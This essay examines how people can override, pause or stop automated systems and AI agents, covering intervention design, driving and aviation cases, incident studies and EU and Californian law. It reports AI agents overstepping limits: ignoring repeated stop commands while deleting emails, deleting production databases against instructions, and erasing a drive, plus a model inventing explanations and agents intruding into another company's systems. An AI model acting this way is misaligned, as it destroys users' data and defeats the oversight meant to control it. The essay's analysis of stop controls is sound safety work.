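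Refusing a step does not always stop an agent from pursuing the same result another way, either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may be objecting to that particular command or to losing the files at all. If she wants to keep the files but the agent assumes she objects only to the command, it may still delete them one at a time.

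## How should an override be built?

An agent that receives only a "no" has to guess what the user objects to and for how long. A better override would let the user change one thing temporarily and leave the rest running. Herrmann uses the term "intervenability" for systems whose controls support such temporary, limited changes.

A temporary override falls between shutting a system down and letting it carry on. It ends after a set time or a single case, but its results can last. If a recruiter overrides software that rejected an applicant, the applicant gets an interview, and the software judges the next person by its usual rules.

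### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand, both for physical processes that run continuously and for software that decides one case at a time:

| Level | What the person does | Physical example | Decision-making example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation, then lets it resume | Suspending a home alarm briefly | Delaying one warehouse order until a storm has passed |
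| 2 | Takes over in detail, or corrects one result | Driving through roadworks by hand | Entering the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes a rule or threshold for the time being | Having the car drive slowly through fine scenery | Taking certain goods off the priority list |
| 4 | Makes a change to see what happens | Raising an alarm's threshold to test whether the alarm was needless | Avoiding one route to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
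| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect later | Watering the garden less for several days | Holding back a type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Manages side effects across several processes | Delaying several appliances until the sun is out | Holding an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

An operator can often handle the same problem at several levels. When maintenance software warns her about a pump, for example, she can ignore the warning (level 1) or raise the threshold at which pressure fluctuations count as a fault (level 3). She can also test the new threshold on past cases in which a pump was failing (level 4). If the software no longer flags those pumps, the new threshold is too high.

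No experiment has tested the order of these levels, and the order is doubtful when time is short. Grabbing the wheel ranks below changing a rule because it takes little planning. But drivers who take over at short notice often do it poorly, while telling a car to slow down is easy. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Herrmann gives the command "slow down" as an example of level 2 but lists driving slowly through a landscape under level 3.

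He also found no complete intervention interface in use, only single functions. One example is the "party button" on many central heating systems, which keeps a house warm for one night without changing the usual schedule.

### A button that ends its own effect

Some truck drivers switch off emergency braking at a motorway entrance and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button for this, similar to the party button, that suspends the assistant for a preset time, then turns it back on and signals that it is active again. The driver can also end the suspension early.

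The forgetful driver in the earlier example went without protection for an average of 12.5 minutes each time he switched the assistant off. A button that suspends the assistant for one minute would reduce that to one minute. Drivers may use an easier control more often, but this driver could press it 12 times as often and still spend slightly less time unprotected.

If the suspension is too short, the assistant may come back on and brake hard while a car is still squeezing in ahead, but if it is too long, the truck goes without protection for no reason. Herrmann leaves it to the organisation to check from experience whether the interval is right.

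An override that lasts for a fixed time works poorly when nobody knows how long the exception will last. *Intervention and EUD*, by Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling, describes a fall detector under the carpet in an elderly woman's home. She wants it off when her grandchildren visit and roll around on the floor. If she suspends it for two hours and they leave after one, she spends the second hour alone with the detector off.

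They suggest that monitoring should resume when she is alone again, which works only if the system can detect that she is alone. If it mistakes the television for a visitor, the detector will stay off all night, so the suspension should also have a maximum length.

### What else the controls need

Herrmann lists further requirements. No empirical studies had established any, so he derived them from general rules of interface design and from examples. The fall detector can illustrate them.

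First, the woman needs to be able to see at a glance whether the detector is on, off or suspended, without having to remember what she did an hour ago. Everyone else who relies on it needs to see this too. If her daughter believes the detector is working, she may not ring to check. If the detector has already raised an alarm and the woman cancels it, the emergency service has to be able to verify that the cancellation came from her home.

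The control needs to be quick to reach, ideally a physical button, but hard to press by accident. The override should have a clear start and end, perhaps with a sound for each. Its scope should also be clear, since a user may want to suspend a detector in the living room but not in the bathroom. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a teenager who sets the blinds to stay down until 2 p.m. so that he can sleep in. If the command covers the whole house, everyone who relies on daylight to wake up will oversleep.

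Undoing an intervention or an alarm may require telling people who have already begun to respond, as well as restoring a setting. Herrmann and colleagues sketch one arrangement in which a woman can cancel a false alarm by entering a five-digit code within a minute, but only once an hour. In another, a relative has five to ten minutes to enter the code, and by then an ambulance may be on its way.

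Finally, the system should keep a record of interventions, preferably with the person's reasons. If the grandchildren come every Sunday afternoon and she suspends the detector every time, permanently changing its Sunday schedule may be better. The system can suggest this change, but Herrmann wants a person to decide and everyone affected to know. The record also shows when she has company and when she is alone, which could help a burglar.

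People may override automation often even when it is right. Herrmann suggests that if drivers press the suspension button at every motorway entrance, the truck could use location data to suspend emergency braking there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab. But the button presses show only that drivers disliked the braking, and some of it may have been necessary because cars cut in at entrances. Someone would have to check how often the braking was necessary before making the change permanent.

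### Commanding a manoeuvre

A driver can change one of an automated car's decisions without taking the wheel if she can command a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and leave the steering to the automation. Some earlier interfaces let drivers approve or veto a lane change the car proposed. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, went further and let the driver and the car negotiate aloud.

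ELI stands for Empowering Language Interaction. When the driver speaks, a small language model translates her words into one of a fixed set of messages, for example that she wants the left lane or sees an obstacle. The model has no direct control of the car. The planning software evaluates her request and answers through a synthetic voice. For a lane change, it gives each reachable lane a score and adds a bonus to the one she asked for:

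*score = planner's own rating + bonus if the driver chose this lane*

Suppose the planner rates the current lane at 0.7 and the left lane at 0.5, and the bonus is 0.3. If she asks for the left lane, the bonus raises its rating to 0.8 and the car changes lanes. If heavy traffic had lowered the left lane's rating to 0.3, the bonus would have raised it only to 0.6, and the car would have stayed where it was. After two rounds of counterproposals, or immediately if the car classifies the situation as unsafe, the screen offers her a forced override. She can also press an override button and drive manually at any time.

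When the car makes the proposal, it allows only a short time for an answer and treats silence as agreement. It calculates how urgent the decision is from the time left before it reaches a stop line or similar point, the end of its lane or the end of its planned path, whichever comes first:

*urgency = (t_safe − time left) ÷ (t_safe − t_crit)*

The result is capped between 0 and 1, and the car decides alone once the result reaches 0.9. If *t_safe* were 6 seconds and *t_crit* 1 second, the car would decide 1.5 seconds before the deadline. If it proposed crossing a junction 5 seconds before reaching the stop line, the driver would have 3.5 seconds to object.

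Twenty-eight people, aged 18 to 46, each drove two routes in a simulator, one with ELI and one with ordinary takeover requests. Vasquez and colleagues recorded 569 negotiations. Drivers let the time run out in 70.9% of negotiations about lane changes and 58.1% of those about merging at junctions. Drivers who did so may have agreed with the car, but some may not have been listening or may have needed more time.

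The reported median response times for drivers who did answer were 0.28 seconds for lane changes and 0.23 seconds for merges, and Vasquez and colleagues conclude that the windows of three to five seconds were long enough. These times may measure only the gap between the end of the car's proposal and the start of the reply, since nobody can hear a spoken proposal, consider it and reply in a quarter of a second. The software also needed 1.45 seconds on average to process what a driver said, which is nearly half of a three-second window unless the clock stops as soon as the driver begins to speak.

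An emergency stop command avoids most of this delay. If the driver says a phrase from a fixed list, the system bypasses the language model and sends the stop command directly to the car. This saves about 1.25 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 metres. It also removes a source of error, because the model misinterpreted 14 of the 163 spoken commands that the researchers could check.

The car's explanations were not fully reliable either. In 17 of 214 spoken messages (8%, though the paper prints 8.7%), the language model contradicted the planning software's message or added something to it. Sometimes it added that a nearby vehicle was blocking a lane change when the planner had given no reason. An invented reason could mislead a driver who is deciding whether to override the car more easily than no reason would.

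Participants took manual control less often with ELI than with takeover requests, which is unsurprising because a takeover request asks the driver to take control. The pattern reversed on one stretch with several stop signs. The car waited there longer than people thought necessary, and some ELI users took over to get it moving, although ELI was designed to accept spoken requests to advance. Some drivers in the JARI simulator may have lost patience with a cautious car in the same way.

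ELI users also had higher skin conductance and less variable heartbeats. Vasquez and colleagues take this as a sign that the users stayed engaged, but stress could have the same effect, and talking itself changes breathing and heart rate. The team reports fewer lane departures and larger safety margins with ELI. Some of that difference may arise because participants drove by hand more often with takeover requests. To find out whether conversation helps, the researchers would need a third group that used buttons to request the same manoeuvres.

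### What control an AI agent leaves its user

A computer agent has no steering wheel, so its user has only the controls that the developer provides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades agents by the role they leave to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed |
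| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, edits the plan and takes over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Answers when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can press an emergency off-switch |

The older ten-level scale describes what the computer does, whereas this one starts from what is left for the person to do. The essay argues that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's ability. They can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a simple one run alone if its task is narrow.

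At level 5, the user is back to choosing between a complete shutdown and letting the agent run, which is what Herrmann wants to avoid. But users can keep the finer controls even if the agent asks fewer questions. A programmer can switch off all of Claude Code's approval requests and still interrupt it, correct it and let it continue. The five levels combine how often an agent asks with what its user can do without being asked, although these are separate decisions.

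*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The other six fell into neither group.

Users may also want to redirect an agent rather than stop it, but five of the 30 products gave them no easy way to intervene or redirect the agent until it had finished. Two of these, Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use, work in a web browser, where an agent that misunderstands a request can quickly make an unwanted purchase. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a company with one faulty invoicing agent might have to halt the rest as well.

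Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. A product may therefore have an undocumented stop button, or a documented one that works badly. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on the entries about their products. Agents also change quickly, and developers may have closed some of the gaps since.

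### When "stop" does not stop the agent

A stop button can fail even when the user presses it in time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. Four of these concern the user's ability to limit, stop or reverse what an AI system does. The researchers counted autonomy as high when the system took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed:

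| Failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 36 |
| The problem is visible, but there is no time to prevent the harm | 60 | 54 |
| The user tries to stop it or hand over to a person, without success | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

An incident can belong to several categories. The counts include only incidents that journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involved chatbots, such as companions that kept making sexual advances after users told them to stop.

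In one of the failed stops, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In an older case, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

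Wang and colleagues note that users who regained control usually did so from outside the interaction. A German man whose Alexa speaker began playing loud music at 2 a.m. could not stop it from his phone. The police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

These cases suggest that when a user tells an agent to stop, the program that runs the agent should block its next action, regardless of how the language model interprets the message. ELI's list of emergency phrases follows the same principle. A stop control should also work from every device on which the user can start the agent.

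The same applies to limits that a user sets in advance. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to make any changes, and it deleted his production database anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against other instructions. If the agent had lacked permission to alter the database, it could not have deleted it, even if it ignored the founder's instruction.

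Some actions finish before anyone can press a stop button. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Requiring approval beforehand or keeping a backup beyond the agent's reach might have prevented the loss. An undo button added afterwards would have had nothing to restore. It would also have failed when Google's Antigravity agent erased a whole drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

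Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between full delegation and switching an agent off. The incidents they collected support this, but cannot show how well such controls would work, because the researchers looked for failures and a user correcting an agent halfway through a task would rarely make the news.

### An agent that books a trip

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a three-night trip to a conference in Lisbon for at most €900. It finds a flight for €320 that she cannot cancel and a hotel room for €450 that she can cancel free of charge until two days before she arrives. (The prices and terms are invented.) How much the agent may do alone depends mainly on what she could lose if she did not answer:

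| Action | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Searching, comparing and filling in forms as far as the payment page | The agent acts alone and keeps a record |
| Reserving a room with free cancellation | It announces the choice and gives her ten minutes to veto it |
| Paying for the flight | It needs her approval |
| Sending her passport details to the airline | It needs her approval |
| Spending more than €900 in total | The payment service refuses |

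If she misses the announcement about the room, she can still cancel the booking later. If she does not answer the question about the flight, the agent waits, although the fare may rise. Models tested on web users to predict when they would want to step in missed too many interventions to replace these fixed rules.

The approval request should contain what she needs to judge the purchase: the total price, the dates and times, the name on the ticket and a statement that the ticket is non-refundable. Her approval should cover only that purchase. If the fare has risen to €410 by the time the agent pays, it has to ask again. The €900 limit should be set in the payment service, for example as a cap on a virtual card, because the agent could misread or ignore a limit in its instructions.

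Now suppose she presses "stop" after the agent has paid for the flight, while it is still comparing hotels. She might want to choose the hotel herself, she might have found a friend to stay with, or the conference might have been cancelled. The agent cannot know which, so "stop" should only prevent further action, which is what she would want in all three cases.

The flight therefore stays booked. Cancelling it would be a new action that she has not asked for, and it would lose her €320. The screen should show that she has a paid, non-refundable flight and no hotel, and that nothing else is in progress. It can then let her resume the task with new instructions, book the room herself, or end the task and keep the flight. If she wants to cancel the flight, the agent should tell her what she would lose before asking for her approval.

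If someone stops the agent after it has sent a booking to the hotel but before it has received a reply, the hotel may already have accepted the booking. The screen should therefore show that the outcome is unknown, not that everything has stopped. The system should check with the hotel without resending the request, since a second request could book a second room.

A forgotten override should leave the system in whichever state does less harm. Emergency braking should turn back on by itself, because a driver who forgets about it is safer with it on. A paused travel agent should stay paused, because if it resumed after ten minutes, it could spend €450 while its user was in a meeting. It should still remind her that she has no hotel booked, since she may otherwise arrive in Lisbon with nowhere to sleep.

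The order of the steps also affects how much a stop costs. If the agent books the flight first and she stops it before it reserves a room, she loses the €320 fare. If it reserves the room first, she can stop it before it pays for the flight and cancel the room for free. If she abandons one trip in 20 between the two bookings, booking the flight first costs her an average of €16 per trip (€320 ÷ 20). When a cheap fare is about to expire and the flight has to come first, the agent can at least check that suitable rooms are available for the remaining €580 before it asks her to approve the flight.

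She may also step in for the same reason on trip after trip. If she has rejected departures before 7 a.m. three times in a row, the agent can offer to leave them out in future. She should decide which trips the rule covers, because someone who refuses to get up at four for a conference may gladly do it for a cheap holiday.

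## Who has a right to override, and when may it be withheld?

A woman who sends a software agent to book her trip instructs it, pays for the result and lives with the consequences, so few people would question her right to stop it. In other systems, these roles fall to different people. The remote supervisor who operates a robotaxi for a company may be able to stop it, and the passenger can ask it to pull over. A pedestrian crossing the road in front of it may have the most to lose but has no control over it.

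The law also treats these people differently. It tends to give operators a way to override the system themselves, and people affected by a decision a right to ask someone else to reconsider it.

### The overseer's stop button

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers' creditworthiness. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These powers apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs the same controls.

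The EU AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to build in the controls where that is technically feasible or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer has to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a recruiting tool, Compliance Kit's company guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* recommends trained staff and a way to override every automatic rejection.

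Two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

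The Act gives a rejected applicant much less power than it gives the overseer. She can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and can complain to a public authority. The authority only has to take her complaint into account, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of who may halt AI systems.

### The applicant's right to a human

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives the applicant a stronger right. Article 22 protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

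This right only lets the applicant make the bank have somebody review its decision, and that person may confirm the refusal. She cannot replace the decision, as she could with an override, or block it, as she could with a veto.

The word "solely" also leaves companies a loophole. If a bank employee signs every refusal, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. European data protection authorities anticipated this argument in their guidelines, under which a token signature does not count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

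The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said that its employee made the decision, SCHUFA could have said that the bank did, and the woman would have been left without the protection of Article 22.

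The judgment does not specify how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A bank that departs from the score in a third of cases has a better argument that its employees make the decisions.

### Dismissal by software

California's SB 947 forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 30 September 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

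California's workplace AI restrictions also cover employers who rely "primarily" on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). In those cases, a person must corroborate the system's output. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker receives a written notice with the decision and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

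TechRadar reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, while National Law Review says they may use the information behind the output as well as personnel records or witness interviews. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner was idle for 90 minutes, but the scanner was broken. A manager who checks its log will see the same 90 idle minutes. She will have to ask the worker or a colleague to learn why it was idle.

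The law covers less than a bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also dealt with hiring, promotion and job assignments. He objected that the earlier bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, HR Dive reports. That concern is fair for software that only suggests who should work a shift. But the narrower law does not protect applicants whom software rejects before a manager sees their applications.

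Another law in the same package protects the operator. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), it ensures that doctors can use their own professional judgment when AI tools help with a patient's care. Without it, a hospital could forbid its doctors to override an AI tool even when the software allows it.

### When a car may overrule its driver

Drivers are both operators and users, and for decades the law assumed that they were always in charge. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allows driving automation if it meets international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore doesn't require every system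 to let the driver override it. Since 2022 it has also accepted an automated system in place of a driver, if the system complies with national law.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets technical rules for cars that keep their lane without the driver watching the road. The driver can override the system by steering firmly enough to show that it is deliberate, or by braking harder than the car does. But the car may weaken or suppress a command if it detects that the command is about to cause a collision, such as when the driver steers towards a lorry alongside.

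Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, tested how people react to a car that takes control while they are driving manually. Twenty-four people each drove two routes in a simulator. On one, a police car sped across a junction as they pulled away from the stop line, and their car braked and swerved to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters distracted them with a smartphone task so that they would miss a turning, and the car braked hard and took it for them.

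Afterwards, 23 of the 24 participants wanted the safety function in their own car. Opinions on the other function were mixed. One liked it because he often got lost, while another disliked it because it felt like an emergency.

During the emergency manoeuvre, most drivers kept pressing the accelerator, apparently because they had not yet understood what was happening. A car that treated the pedal as an override would have driven on into the path of the police car. When the car took the turning, drivers steered against it, braked or accelerated. They were trying to keep control of a car that was following their route against their wishes, so this resistance deserves more weight than continued pressure on the accelerator.

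Maurer and colleagues conclude that drivers are clearly open to a car that can override them. Yet when a questionnaire asked about trust and control in general terms, only eight participants were willing to hand over control in critical situations. Ten said it would depend, and six wanted to drive without automation. The most likely reason for the gap is that the simulated car had just saved them from a crash and had never braked for a police car that was not there. Fourteen participants said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically, and only two said they would continue.

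The case for this kind of override is that the driver has no time to respond to a warning, and other people may be in the way. The objection is that the car may be wrong and take control, without warning, from a driver who was right. Both arguments depend on how often the car is wrong, which the experiment did not examine.

### Hard and soft limits in the air

Aircraft makers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether pilots should be able to override automated limits. Boeing uses soft limits, which pilots can override, while Airbus normally uses hard limits, which they can't.

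The argument for Airbus's hard limits is that a pilot in an emergency can pull the stick all the way back without judging how much the aircraft can bear. When an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, the software kept the captain from stalling. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had reduced his nose-up commands in the last seconds, so the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have.

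Defenders of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, roughly twice the load that certification rules require such aircraft to withstand. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. Airbus's limits would have stopped the crew from pulling that hard, although they might also have prevented the dive.

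Hard limits are most dangerous when the software has bad data. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings, and the flight computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured. A limit that guards against pilots' errors therefore also needs an override that pilots can use within seconds when the computer is wrong.

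### The locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, during a hot spell in Colorado, about 22,000 customers of the energy company Xcel could not turn up their air conditioning. Their smart thermostats displayed a message about an energy emergency and stayed locked for hours. Some customers told Denver7, a local television station, that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C).

The customers had all joined a scheme that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year for letting Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. They could usually override an adjustment. Xcel said this was the first time in six years that it had blocked overrides, and blamed an unexpected power plant outage combined with the heat.

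The case for the lock is that one household's override affects everybody on the grid. If each of the 22,000 air conditioners would otherwise draw 3 kilowatts, switching them all off saves 66 megawatts. A family that overrides the lock gets a cool house and reduces that saving by only 0.005%, so overriding makes sense for each family alone. But if every family does it, the saving disappears and the whole neighbourhood may lose power, including people who never joined the scheme.

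Xcel also pointed out that the customers had volunteered. But agreeing to a scheme in which the override has always worked is not quite the same as agreeing to lose it, even if the contract allows both. Some may also have been at greater risk from the heat than when they enrolled, and a customer with a newborn or a heart condition cannot wait for the emergency to end.

The strongest objection is that Xcel allowed no exceptions to the lock. It could have kept most of the saving while letting people opt out for medical reasons, or restoring control once a home became dangerously hot. If 5% of households had opted out, the saving in the example would have fallen only from 66 to about 63 megawatts. Charging a fee to override would be less fair, because wealthier customers could buy their way out.

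### Who can halt an AI agent?

Xcel could lock the thermostats because it controlled them all from one place. An AI agent often runs on equipment belonging to several companies, and Perez argues that the law has not settled which of them must be able to stop it or who can order them to. *The Law of Stop* identifies six places where somebody could halt an agent:

| Where to halt it | Who usually controls this | What the halt may leave behind |
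|---|---|---|
| The AI model's output | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The agent's connections to tools and websites | The deployer | An agent that tries another route |
| The server running the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | A program that somebody or something restarts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program, with requests already sent |
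| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Messages, payments and other completed actions |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | The same, and possibly damaged logs |

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that has reason to believe a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use of the system, but no public authority can shut the system down. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam lets authorities require a suspension after a serious incident. None of the 40 covers the servers, processors or power supply.

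Perez proposes two main remedies. Every company that controls one of the six places would have to maintain a way to halt the agent there. In an emergency, a public agency could also order cloud companies and other infrastructure operators to interrupt a particular activity. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time and set conditions for restarting, and the companies could ask for a prompt review. The system would also have to check that a stop command came from someone entitled to give it. In one test, an agent shut itself down and handed over its privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

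To see what usually prevents a stop, Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI, and resolved the contested cases. In 972 of them (80%), nobody and nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Perez then asked whether somebody could have stopped it, and if not, whether the technology or the legal authority was missing. Combining the totals and rates in the article gives this breakdown:

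| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but not used | Technology missing | Authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 155 | 190 | 71 | 467 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 25 | 34 |
| Agent | 120 | 38 | 47 | 30 | 5 |

Missing authority is the largest category across all systems, which supports Perez's claim that stopping AI is mainly a legal problem, but it is the smallest category for agents. Perez acknowledges that people more often lacked the technology to stop agents than the authority, and uses this to justify the duty to maintain a way to halt them. But the most common failure with agents was that nobody used an available stop, which happened in 47 of the 82 incidents that continued. Neither of the two main proposals would necessarily have changed this.

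These numbers have several weaknesses. Perez warns that the models were least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. The agents include many cars and robots, and only six of the 30 cases of missing technology involved software agents, the kind that the six places describe. Much of the apparent gap in authority comes from classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Perez also never classified a stop as impossible, because technology that somebody could in principle have built counted as merely missing. A database of harm will also leave out many systems that somebody stopped in time.

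Recent events support the first proposal better than the second. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The government had the authority to do this, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and a public agency would not have known whom to order to stop them, but Hugging Face was able to stop the intrusion from its own side.

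Emergency orders would also have come too late to stop the coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. They suit harm that continues for hours or days, as when an agent keeps placing fraudulent orders after its owner has disappeared. Even then, a mistaken emergency order could cut off a hospital that uses the same servers, so an agency needs to know what else an order would shut down before issuing it.

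### When a right exists but nobody uses it

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that people walked past him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Riders had the same right to press the button both times, though a single comparison cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

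Professionals also leave such rights unused. Pilots who are poorly lined up or flying too fast before landing are supposed to abandon the approach and go around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so only about 3% of the time. These pilots had the training and authority to go around, so more instructions about their right to do so would probably have achieved little. Airlines have turned to automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

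In other cases people do not know enough to use the control. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and two aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Pilots could disable the software with two switches, but Boeing had left the software out of the flight manual, so the first crew did not know about it. The second crew had been told about it and used the switches, but the override procedure did not work well enough at their speed. They could not move the heavily loaded tail surface by hand, so they turned the power back on.

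Office reviewers can be just as short of time. If a bank gives an employee 400 automated refusals to review in an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. She may have every power that Article 14 requires and still lack the time to read a file, let alone call the applicant. The article sets no minimum time for a review.

Employers can also give the authority to stop a system to someone other than the person who notices a problem. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Many people who oversee AI systems have no equivalent way to recommend a shutdown. A bank employee who notices that the software rejects every applicant from one postcode can reverse the refusals she handles, but she may have no way to get the system suspended.

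A reviewer may also expect trouble if she tries to override the system. Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR protects reviewers from punishment the way stop-work authority protects workers in some dangerous industries.

Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for an overseer who takes the blame without having real control. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one interviewee complains that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. A company may then respond to a wrongful refusal by pointing out that its employee could have reversed it. A court should test that claim by asking about her workload that day and what happened to the last person who reversed a refusal.
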